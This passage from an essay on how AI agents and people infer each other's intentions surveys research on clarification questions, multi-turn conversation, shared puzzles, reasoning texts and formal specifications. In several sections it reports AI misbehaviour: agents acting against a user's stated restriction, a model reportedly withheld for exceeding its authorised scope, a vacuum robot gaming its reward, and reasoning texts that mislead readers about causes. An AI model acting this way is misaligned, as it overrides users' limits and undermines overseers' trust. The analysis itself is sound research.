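| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
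| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

With the strong warning, Llama classified 52% of the reports correctly and Qwen 50%, but accuracy gives missed and needless questions equal weight. If a missed question adds 4 penalty points and a needless one adds 1, then over 100 reports, half of them shortened, Qwen gets 200 points, Llama about 59 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 38. A model that asks almost every time is annoying, but under these invented weights it does much better than one that never asks.

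This makes Llama look better than it is, since a question helps only if it gets useful information. Llama tended to ask very general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. In a separate test that required models to ask questions, it solved 54% as many problems from shortened reports as from complete ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many. The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They needed about four questions per problem, compared with six for Qwen.

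These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a busy programmer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that GPT-4o removed more technical detail than real users usually leave out, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

### When the right reading is on no list

The act-or-ask rule can fail completely if the right reading isn't among those the agent considers. Suppose Pete's mother actually wants a physiotherapist to visit her at home. If the agent considers only A and B, this third reading has a prior probability of zero, and it stays at zero whatever the evidence, because updating only multiplies the prior.

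The agent can then be confident and badly wrong. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05, but the probability that Pete wants a home visit is actually 0.3, with A and B sharing the rest in the same proportion. If acting on A loses 10 when Pete wants either of the other options, the average loss is 3.35, not the 0.5 that the agent calculated. The agent books without asking. Even if it had asked whether Pete preferred the best-rated clinic or a nearby one, he might have picked one of the two without mentioning a home visit.

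Reserving some probability for "something else" would make the agent more cautious, but it wouldn't show what to offer instead. Asking Pete an open question might, if he knows that his mother wants a home visit. But he may never have thought about it, in which case the right interpretation is missing from both the agent's list and his own.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built a test around incomplete requests. In their main example, the owner of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that payments that time out have usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. The owner can't warn the agent because they don't know the payments went through, but the agent could find out by reading the records.

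The test has 64 tasks in software and research, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. The agent may submit its work up to four times. After each failed attempt, a simulated user describes what went wrong in practice, such as a double charge. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the work met all five requirements.

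| Model | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, by fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |

These agents had instructions to treat the request as evidence and investigate for themselves. When Liu and colleagues told them to follow the request literally, the eight strongest models met even fewer requirements on the first attempt, by 16 to 34 percentage points. So the models can infer some of what a user has left out, but far from all of it. After feedback, they often fixed the failure the user described without finding the rule behind it.

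The researchers designed every task to have serious gaps, so the 53-point drop for GPT-5.6-Sol doesn't measure how often it fails ordinary requests. The all-or-nothing scoring also makes the drop look steeper. When individual requirements are counted, the model's score fell from 89% to 49%. Gaps are common in real work, though. In 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, 56% of first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

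### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often supply the missing details as a conversation goes on. In principle, a model should handle this easily by updating its estimate of what the person wants with each message. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

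In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user explains that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before the last message, the answer seems to be three hours. With melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to change its answer.

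Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored an average of 90% when given the whole instruction and 65% when given it in pieces. The paper's headline figure, a 39% drop, is the average of the relative losses. Splitting the instruction removed little information, since models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message.

The main effect was that the models' scores became less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by 16% on average, but the gap between it and the 10th more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model with the same user could do well or badly depending largely on chance. Models tended to guess missing details, offer a full answer too early and then build on it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages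 and neglected the ones in between.

Repeating the request partly helps. In a test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the original instruction, 59% when the instruction came in pieces, and 77% when it came in pieces and the user restated everything at the end. The final message contained all the necessary information, so something earlier in the conversation must still have lowered the score.

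Newer models show the same weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the new loss seems to be measured against results from the list of pieces, and the old one was measured against results from the original instruction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also repeated the test with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model could look up documents.

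To test whether models' own replies were causing failures, Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and generated the final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on writing code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is worth keeping. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, about half the failed conversations succeeded after the change, and 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these results would probably have changed on a rerun anyway, since the models don't always give the same answer twice.

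There is some disagreement about why language models do worse when a request is spread over several messages. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models can do the tasks but misunderstand what users want. It adds a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, and reports that this significantly reduces the loss in performance. But misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested conversations in which users withdrew or replaced earlier requirements. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as outdated information increased. Supplying the correct final version of the request helped, but models still did worse than when they received the same request in a single message.

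Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß examined what happens when users try to correct models in conversations about maths questions in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*. Some models almost completely resisted appropriate corrections, while others were easily persuaded to make mistakes. Neither kind handles corrections well, because a correction is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, but the user can also be wrong.

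### Solving a puzzle with a partner

The multi-turn experiments used simulated users, who never get bored or adapt to the model the way people do. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested 40 people in the UK, each working with GPT-4.1. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had 24 pieces to choose from, many of them similar. They exchanged text messages to recreate the pattern. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, using the same four pieces in different arrangements.

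Half the people were helpers and half were workers. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress. These pairs produced significantly more exact matches, as human pairs had in earlier studies. But accuracy didn't improve significantly from one puzzle to the next in either condition, even though the same pieces recurred.

When human partners can't see each other's work, they usually talk more to compensate. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about the same number of words with or without a shared view, and without one they asked for clarification and corrected each other less often. In one exchange, a worker asked whether a piece was in the right place. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see their progress and gave the next instruction without asking what they had done. In another, the helper told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the correction in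 the next puzzle.

People and GPT-4.1 didn't really develop a common vocabulary. GPT-4.1 kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", whereas people soon shortened theirs to "the checkerboard". Some people adopted the identification numbers from GPT-4.1's software and sent messages like "put ID0 on 0,0". In Brennan's card experiments, pairs of people settled on names together, but here the people did most of the adapting.

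The study is small and covers only one model, GPT-4.1, from 2025. No human pairs solved the same puzzles, so the comparison with people relies on earlier research. GPT-4.1 may also have made some of its mistakes because it misperceived the patterns. Even so, the repeated correction is a clear case of a model receiving information about what its partner wanted and failing to use it later.

Telling a model to check its understanding may not be enough. In *Social Veil*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired models with simulated partners who were vague, indirect or upset, and mutual understanding fell by more than 45% on average. Instructions to ask questions and paraphrase did little to restore it. However, the researchers tested small or old models and told some of the partners to withhold confirmation, so even an excellent question might not have helped.

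### Misreading a request and disregarding it

An agent can also interpret a request correctly and still act against it. In a misreading, the agent's estimate of what the person wants is wrong, and the agent acts on that estimate. In disregarding, the estimate is right, but something else leads the agent to act against it. The cause could be a tendency, learned in training, to finish tasks whatever the restrictions, and it need not involve anything like defiance.

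Suppose Lucy tells her agent to find a clinic but leave the booking to her, and it books an appointment anyway. It may have interpreted her instruction to mean that she would handle the payment. Or it may have interpreted the instruction correctly and booked because its training rewarded completed appointments. Lucy can't tell which happened from the confirmation email, since it is the same in both cases.

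The difference isn't always clear. An agent might interpret a restriction correctly at the start of a long task and lose track of it an hour later, as GPT-4.1 did with the correction about the rotated piece. Its estimate of what the person wants is then wrong by the time it acts, but clearer wording at the start might not have helped.

Detailed records can sometimes show whether an agent misread a request or disregarded it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in their test. In 10% of them, the agent acted on a user's mistaken belief although the project's records contradicted it, which looks like a misreading. In 21%, the agent ran a trial that printed the violation, but no later edit fixed it. This is closer to disregarding the request, though the agent may have failed to understand the message.

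Experiments can provide further evidence. If plainly restating a restriction just before the agent acts stops the violations, the agent had probably misread it or lost track of it. If violations continue, or become more common when the agent has reason to think nobody is checking, it is more likely that the agent is disregarding the restriction. Asking the agent whether an action is allowed is a weaker test because, as with GPT-4o's rhyme scheme, a model may state a rule correctly without following it.

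In September 2026, Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Let $r$ be this report, $D$ the hypothesis that the model disregarded its limits and $M$ the hypothesis that it misread them. The formula for inferring intent can be applied to the model's behaviour too:

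$$\frac{p(D \mid r)}{p(M \mid r)} = \frac{p(r \mid D)}{p(r \mid M)} \times \frac{p(D)}{p(M)}$$

Either failure would lead to actions outside the authorised scope, so the report is about equally likely under both hypotheses. The first ratio on the right is then close to 1, and the report alone barely changes the odds. Telling the two apart would take details such as the exact wording of the limits, the model's records from before each violation, and the results of repeating the tests with clearer instructions. OpenAI would have good reason to hold the model back in either case, but clearer instructions could fix a misreading and would do little about a model that already represents its limits correctly and exceeds them.

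## How people misread machines

Lucy can't tell from a confirmation email whether her agent misread her instruction or disregarded it. Like her, people who use machines often see a few outward signs and have to infer the rest. They tend to read those signs as they would read another person's. Suchman's doctoral thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985, published as a book in 1987), showed how this goes wrong when people make photocopies.

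### A photocopier with a help system

The large photocopier had an attached computer that was supposed to act as an expert on using it. The computer displayed questions about what the user wanted to copy and how. It matched the answers to a plan for that kind of job and displayed the plan's instructions on a screen, a step or two at a time. Sensors registered a few changes in the copier, such as a cover closing. After each change, the program searched the plan for the first step that still needed doing and displayed the instruction for it.

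Suchman videotaped people who had never used the system. Some worked in pairs, which helped because two people sharing a job have to tell each other what they think is going on. She transcribed the sessions in four columns. The first held everything the users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, and the second held the few actions it could. The third held what the machine did, and the fourth held the designers' reason for it. Most of what made the users' behaviour understandable was in the first column.

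In one session, two people want two-sided copies of a bound document. They first have to copy it page by page using a hinged part called the Bound Document Aid. They open the Aid and put a page on the glass. The next instruction is to slide the document cover left until it latches. The document cover is inside the Aid, but they mistake the whole Aid for the cover and shut it.

The display changes, and one user concludes that the other must have done the step correctly. The other doubts it and says, "I didn't slide anything firmly to the left, I just banged it down." But they take the new display to be the next instruction, when it's actually an earlier one. The machine has detected only that the Aid is shut, and because this job requires it to be open, the program has gone back to the instruction for opening it.

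Several users got stuck in this loop and explained it in different ways. One pair reread the instructions, saw that they had done everything, and decided that the machine would do the rest. After waiting a while, they guessed that it wanted them to reposition the page, as if it could detect how the page lay on the glass. Another pair opened the Aid again, looked more carefully, and found the real document cover.

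Suchman argues that users were applying expectations from conversation, where each turn responds to the one before.

| What the machine does | What users take it to mean | What has actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Displays a new instruction | The last action was right | A sensor has registered a change that fits the plan |
| Does nothing | The last action is incomplete | No sensor has registered the change that the program needs |
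| Displays an earlier instruction | Do it again, or fix a mistake | A condition that the program needs no longer holds |

The users' readings are reasonable, and would usually be right if they were dealing with another person. A colleague who saw someone shut the wrong part would say so rather than silently return to an earlier instruction.

Sometimes the machine seemed more attentive than it was. One user began to ask where the Bound Document Aid was, and the display changed to a picture of it before the user had finished the question. This was a coincidence. The display changed when the machine had finished setting its control panel, and it would have done so even if nobody had spoken.

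Users also saw mistakes where there were none. Two people who had asked for five copies of a bound document got only one. This was correct at that stage because the machine needed a single unbound copy to work from, but they thought something had failed and asked each other what to do. The display didn't help because the sensors had detected no problem.

Others made a real mistake without noticing. They wanted four copies of a multi-page document, but loaded only the first page, although this machine needed all the pages at once. It made four copies of that page. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at the display, which showed only that the copies had been made. She replaced the first page with the second and waited for the machine to start, but the program would not continue until she removed the original.

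Suchman's broader explanation is that the designers confused a plan with the activity it describes. They assumed that anyone who followed the instructions was carrying out the plan, so they treated a closed cover as a sign that a page was on the glass and the person was ready to print. This works as long as people do what the designers predicted. When someone does something else that triggers the same sensor, the program responds as if they had done what was predicted.

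Suchman chose first-time users and tasks she knew were difficult, and she analysed transcripts instead of counting errors. Her study can therefore show how these misunderstandings arise but not how common they are. An assistant that listens might now catch the remark about getting one copy instead of five. But a chatbot receives only what someone types, so it would miss the users' most revealing remarks, which they made to each other.

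### Norman's two gulfs

In 1986, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gaps between a person and a machine. In the gulf of execution, the person knows what they want but not how to get the machine to do it. In the gulf of evaluation, the machine has done something, and the person can't tell what it was or whether it helped.

The pair who shut the Bound Document Aid had both problems, since they operated the wrong part and then misread the result. The pair who got one copy had only the second problem, because they had done everything correctly but couldn't tell that the job was still in progress.

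In the vocabulary experiments of the 1980s, the gulf of execution was wide because people's first choice of command usually failed. Language models have narrowed it by accepting ordinary wording. But the gulf of evaluation may have become harder to notice. An unrecognised command produced an error message, while a model usually gives a fluent answer even when it has misunderstood the request.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes earlier research in which non-experts expected a plain description of what they wanted to be enough. When the result was poor, they mistakenly blamed the model's abilities instead of their own instructions. Someone who thinks this has no reason to try different wording. Users of program synthesisers, which generate code from a specification, had almost the opposite misconception, believing that more information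 would always improve the result.

Other people's descriptions of a machine also affect what we believe about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) tested short messages that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The messages changed people's beliefs about whether models could, for example, have intentions. To some degree, they also affected how people relied on a model's answers when looking things up.

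### What one answer suggests about the next

Nobody can test a model on every task, so people try a few questions and generalise from the answers. This works fairly well with other people, since someone who can do university physics can almost certainly add fractions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make such inferences about language models.

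Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and reasoning.

People didn't revise their estimate for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed more likely to change someone's mind. They also trained a version of BERT to predict when people would revise. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people learn more from failures.

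A model with more abilities can be worse for a user who generalises badly. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user works out the first model's limits and asks it only arithmetic questions, and it gets all ten right. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do any mathematics, and asks it ten questions of each type. It gets 20 of the 30 right and fails the single-variable questions.

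To check for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the models' answers. Let $b$ be a person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The first part rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The weight $\alpha$ reflects how bad a wrong answer is. Each value of $\alpha$ describes a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 1$ means a threshold of 50% and $\alpha = 99$ means 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them so that perfect expectations would give each model a score of 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

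| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable model, scored highest at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

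The evidence for that conclusion is fairly thin. GPT-4 still led at the 90% threshold, and at 99% it was only 0.013 behind Alpaca. The beliefs in this comparison were also predicted by BERT, not collected directly from participants. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means people would have given those wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whether the model was weak or strong.

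Because of the scaling, the scores also don't show how many answers each model gets wrong. A model that gets 10 questions in 100 wrong could score slightly lower than one that gets 60 wrong, even though people relying on the first would make far fewer mistakes. So the table is better evidence that people trust wrong answers from all these models than that they'd be safer with a weaker one.

People who saw Llama-2 (70B) correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Others saw it correctly track football players as they swapped positions, but it failed on a nearly identical problem.

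The models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones would have little trouble with these examples. People's habit of generalising is probably older and more persistent. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. People also tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own.

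### Expecting a machine to share one's preferences

Many decisions that people hand to agents have no single correct answer, because the best choice depends on things such as how much risk someone accepts or how long they're willing to wait. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices of this kind, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

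In every problem, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. Pete could have made the same mistake if he assumed that an agent would avoid rush hour because he would.

The researchers describe these errors with a simple model. Write $a$ for a person's own choice, $\bar{a}$ for the average person's choice, and $d$ for the difference between the machine's choice and that average. The person predicts that the machine will choose

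$$\rho a + (1-\rho)\bar{a} + rd$$

where $\rho$ measures how far they project their own preferences onto the machine, and $r$ is the share of the machine's difference from people that they anticipate. An accurate predictor has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$.

Suppose the average person would put £50 of £100 into a risky investment and the machine would put in £80, so $d$ is £30. A cautious person would put in £20. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.2, the cautious person expects the machine to invest (0.5 × £20) + (0.5 × £50) + (0.2 × £30) = £41, about half of the £80 it would actually invest.

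Improving the machine can therefore make a user worse off. In another invented example, a user with average preferences expects the machine to differ from people by only half as much as it does. The loss from delegating a decision is the square of the actual difference, while deciding personally loses the user 20 in time and errors. If the difference is 10, the user expects to lose 5² = 25 by delegating, so decides personally and loses 20. If developers reduce the difference to 8, the user expects to lose only 4² = 16, so delegates and actually loses 8² = 64 instead of 20.

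He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of such systems made better predictions. Other participants, who predicted people's choices instead, projected their own preferences about as much but were substantially more accurate. This suggests that projection is a general habit, and that it causes fewer errors when people predict each other because their preferences are more alike.

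GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers accept that newer ones may behave more as people expect. But they think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto them, because users with different preferences make different predictions about the same output, and those predictions can't all be right. An agent with detailed information about its user could reduce the problem, though it might still miss things that affect the user's choice.

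### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models seem to offer a better view of how they work, because users can sometimes read the steps they write before answering. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could identify which steps depended on which.

The researchers used texts in which two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved simple school maths problems. They measured dependence by deleting sentences:

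1. They split the text into sentences and picked a target sentence.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept everything else, including the original problem.
3. The model wrote the target sentence again, using a setting that removes random variation.
4. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a scale from 0 to 10.

A rating of 2 or lower meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or higher meant that it didn't. The researchers left out the cases in between. They also read 200 of the sentences themselves and agreed with the ratings. In symbols, for a model $M$, a problem $q$ and earlier sentences $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$, the target $s_t$ depends on $s_c$ when

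$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1} \text{ without } s_c)$$

where $\not\approx$ means that the two outputs differ in meaning.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if deleted. It also gave the beginning of the changed sentence as a hint.

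In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is which earlier sentence led the model to the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts to write about what it should find first. The earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem is an obvious choice, but deleting it makes no real difference, probably because the model can still get the distance from the problem itself.

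Participants got 29% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. People with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

Majority opinion wasn't much better. At least half the participants agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, but that answer was right only 40% of the time according to the main text, or 42% according to the abstract. Both figures come from a small set of questions.

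Scores also depended on which model wrote the text. People got 38% right for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that those texts led readers towards particular wrong answers. Readers may look for the sentence that best justifies the target, as they would in a person's argument, but the correct answer is the sentence that caused the model to write the target.

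The result doesn't show that reasoning text is useless or has no effect on the answer. The test checks whether deleting a sentence changes the next one, which may happen only because the model does the same steps in a different order. It also can't detect when two sentences supply the same information. If both give the distance, deleting one may change nothing, even though deleting both would change the next sentence. A reader who picked one of them would be marked wrong despite having found information that the model used.

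The experiment also doesn't test whether people can spot something alarming that a model writes openly, such as a plan to ignore an instruction, which may be easier than tracing causes between sentences. Levy and colleagues note that they used only easy maths problems and two open models, so the result may differ for harder tasks or commercial systems. Still, their finding undermines the common assumption that someone who can follow a reasoning text can also tell how the model reached its answer.

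### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Helping people understand a machine may do more good than improving the machine's model of people. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) calls for research to focus on how people and machines model each other. It cites an experiment in which an agent's ability to model its human partner made no significant difference to the team's performance, but the partner's understanding of the agent did matter.

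Better explanations may not be enough if the machine uses concepts that people lack. Models' concepts already differ from ours in some ways, such as which birds count as typical. A game-playing program could have useful concepts that no person has thought of.

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In work first released in 2023, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search favored with worse ones it had explored. They then looked for directions in the network's vectors that separated the two.

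They used two tests to choose which directions to teach. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether this version chose the expected moves in new positions. To test whether the concept was new, they checked whether its direction fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried again with new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time.

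This suggests that people can learn something from a machine's internal representations that isn't in the human record of the game. But there were only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to the program's style. The concepts also had no names or definitions, so a player who chose the right move might have learned a different idea that happened to lead to it. And few users of ordinary software know their task as well as a grandmaster knows chess.

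John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people need new words for the concepts machines use, because existing words come with human meanings. Researchers can add an invented word to a language model, give it its own vector, and adjust only that vector until prompts containing the word produce the kind of response they want. Hewitt and his colleagues created one word that controlled the length of answers and another that made repeated answers more varied.

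Both words represent ideas that people already had, so they show how to teach a model a human concept more precisely. Teaching a person a machine's concept this way is harder because researchers can't adjust a vector in someone's head. The person would have to learn the word from examples, as the grandmasters did, or from a definition.

In a follow-up later that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to define the invented words. To check a definition, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and tested whether it had a similar effect. Some definitions passed but contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that change a model's behaviour in the intended way although people see no connection in meaning. A definition can therefore work as an instruction to the model and still mislead a person who reads it.

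In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues examined which representations a model can put into words. If a model can describe a representation, people may be able to ask about it in ordinary language. They would still need evidence that the answer describes what is inside the model. One way to get it is to change the representation and check whether the model's description and behaviour change to match.

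Even an accurate description could be incomplete, because it would leave out any representation the model can't put into words. Lucy's agent might correctly report that it ranked clinics by distance and ratings. If it also ranked clinics with simple booking forms higher but couldn't express this, she would have no reason to suspect it.

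## How to design systems that must interpret human intent

Lucy may never find out everything that affected her agent's ranking of clinics. But the agent's designers can decide how she states her request, what she sees before the agent acts, and how easily she can correct it. They first have to choose how much of the request to put in a formal language, where fixed rules govern every expression, and how much in ordinary words.

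### Dijkstra against programming in ordinary language

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against instructing computers in ordinary language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). People who wanted to give instructions in English or Dutch expected the machine to take over some of their work. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface adds work of its own, so changing the interface can easily give both sides more to do.

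Dijkstra's main argument was that formal languages rule out nonsense. Machine code had almost no redundancy, so a slip often produced a wrong answer. Later programming languages turned many slips into error messages, though he noted that some people found these more annoying than wrong results. He also pointed to mathematics, where symbols let schoolchildren do what had once taken a genius. He thought ordinary language feels natural because it makes it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious."

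Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in our native tongues would be as hard to make as to use. Engineers have since made them, but his doubt about using them is better supported. Language models still lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces, and they tend to return a fluent answer where a programming language would return an error. However, his comparison with programming languages applies better to programmers than to Lucy, who would probably phone the clinics herself rather than write a program if she couldn't use ordinary words.

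### An exact statement of the wrong wish

A formal text can be exact and still specify the wrong thing, as did the line that sent clowns to the post office. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

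In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Suppose it earns one point per gram and the room contains 10 grams. If it cleans the room once, it earns 10 points. If it keeps dumping the dirt back out and cleans it up 50 times in all, it earns 500. The rule isn't ambiguous, and the robot follows it correctly.

Experts can miss mistakes in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Automated testing exposed the gap, and the corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the result.

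Formal proof can't solve this problem by itself, because it only checks a program against a specification. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that nobody can guarantee that a program matches an intention that exists only in the user's mind. Somebody has to ask the user, which usually means going back to ordinary language or examples.

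### Fixing the parts that can be checked

One practical compromise is to formalise only what software can check, such as dates, sums, identities and permissions, and leave the rest to conversation. A separate program then checks each action against the formalised parts, however the language model has interpreted the rest. If Lucy's agent has no permission to pay, a payment will fail even if a clinic's web page leads the model to attempt it.

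Lahiri describes a range of options between ordinary language and complete formal specifications. Single examples take the least effort. If someone asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. One example of the right output shows which they mean, without a formal definition of "duplicate". Specialised languages are at the other end of the range, and are so complete that software can generate the program from the specification.

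A partial specification can fail by rejecting good results or by accepting bad ones. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct results, and measures its completeness by making small changes to correct results and counting how many of the altered ones it rejects:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{altered results rejected}}{\text{altered results tried}}$$

Suppose Lucy's mother needs eight sessions, and her agent's first rule is that the driver must be free for every session.

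| Wrong plan | Driver must be free | Driver must be free, and there must be eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sessions | Accepts | Rejects |
| Eight sessions, one during the driver's meeting | Rejects | Rejects |
| No sessions | Accepts | Rejects |
| Eight sessions in rush hour | Accepts | Accepts |

The first rule has a completeness of 1/4 on these plans, and specifying the number of sessions raises it to 3/4. A plan with no sessions passes the first rule for the same reason that an empty list passed the experts' specification. The rush-hour plan passes both versions because neither covers traffic.

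The evidence for partial specifications comes mostly from software. According to Lahiri, language models wrote conditions that caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds from real Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. A more formal system, 3DGen, produced verified parsers (programs that read incoming data) for 20 network formats. Lahiri is arguing for more research and draws heavily on his own group's work, and he acknowledges that most results come from benchmark problems. Similar measurements for payments or permissions are hard to find, so applying this approach to Lucy's errand relies partly on analogy.

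The requirements that are easiest to check aren't always the ones that matter. The 20-mile limit was easy to check, but it didn't rule out University Hospital. Required fields can also create false precision. If a form requires Lucy to enter the number of sessions per week, she may turn "biweekly or something" into a 2 that looks as reliable as the doctor's own figure. A better system would let her mark the field "unknown", record where each value came from, and treat a gap in a clinic's timetable as free only if the clinic has declared the timetable complete.

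### Asking about a concrete case

The parts left to conversation need another safeguard, which is to show the person how the machine has interpreted them before it acts. Researchers have tested this with programmers. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that works like this:

1. A language model writes several programs that might satisfy the request, along with some tests, each pairing an input with an output.
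2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that best separates the programs and asks whether the output is right.
4. It discards the programs that disagree with the user's answer, then repeats the process if necessary.

If $a$ programs pass a test and $b$ fail it, TiCoder ranks the test by

$$\frac{\min(a, b)}{\max(a, b)}$$

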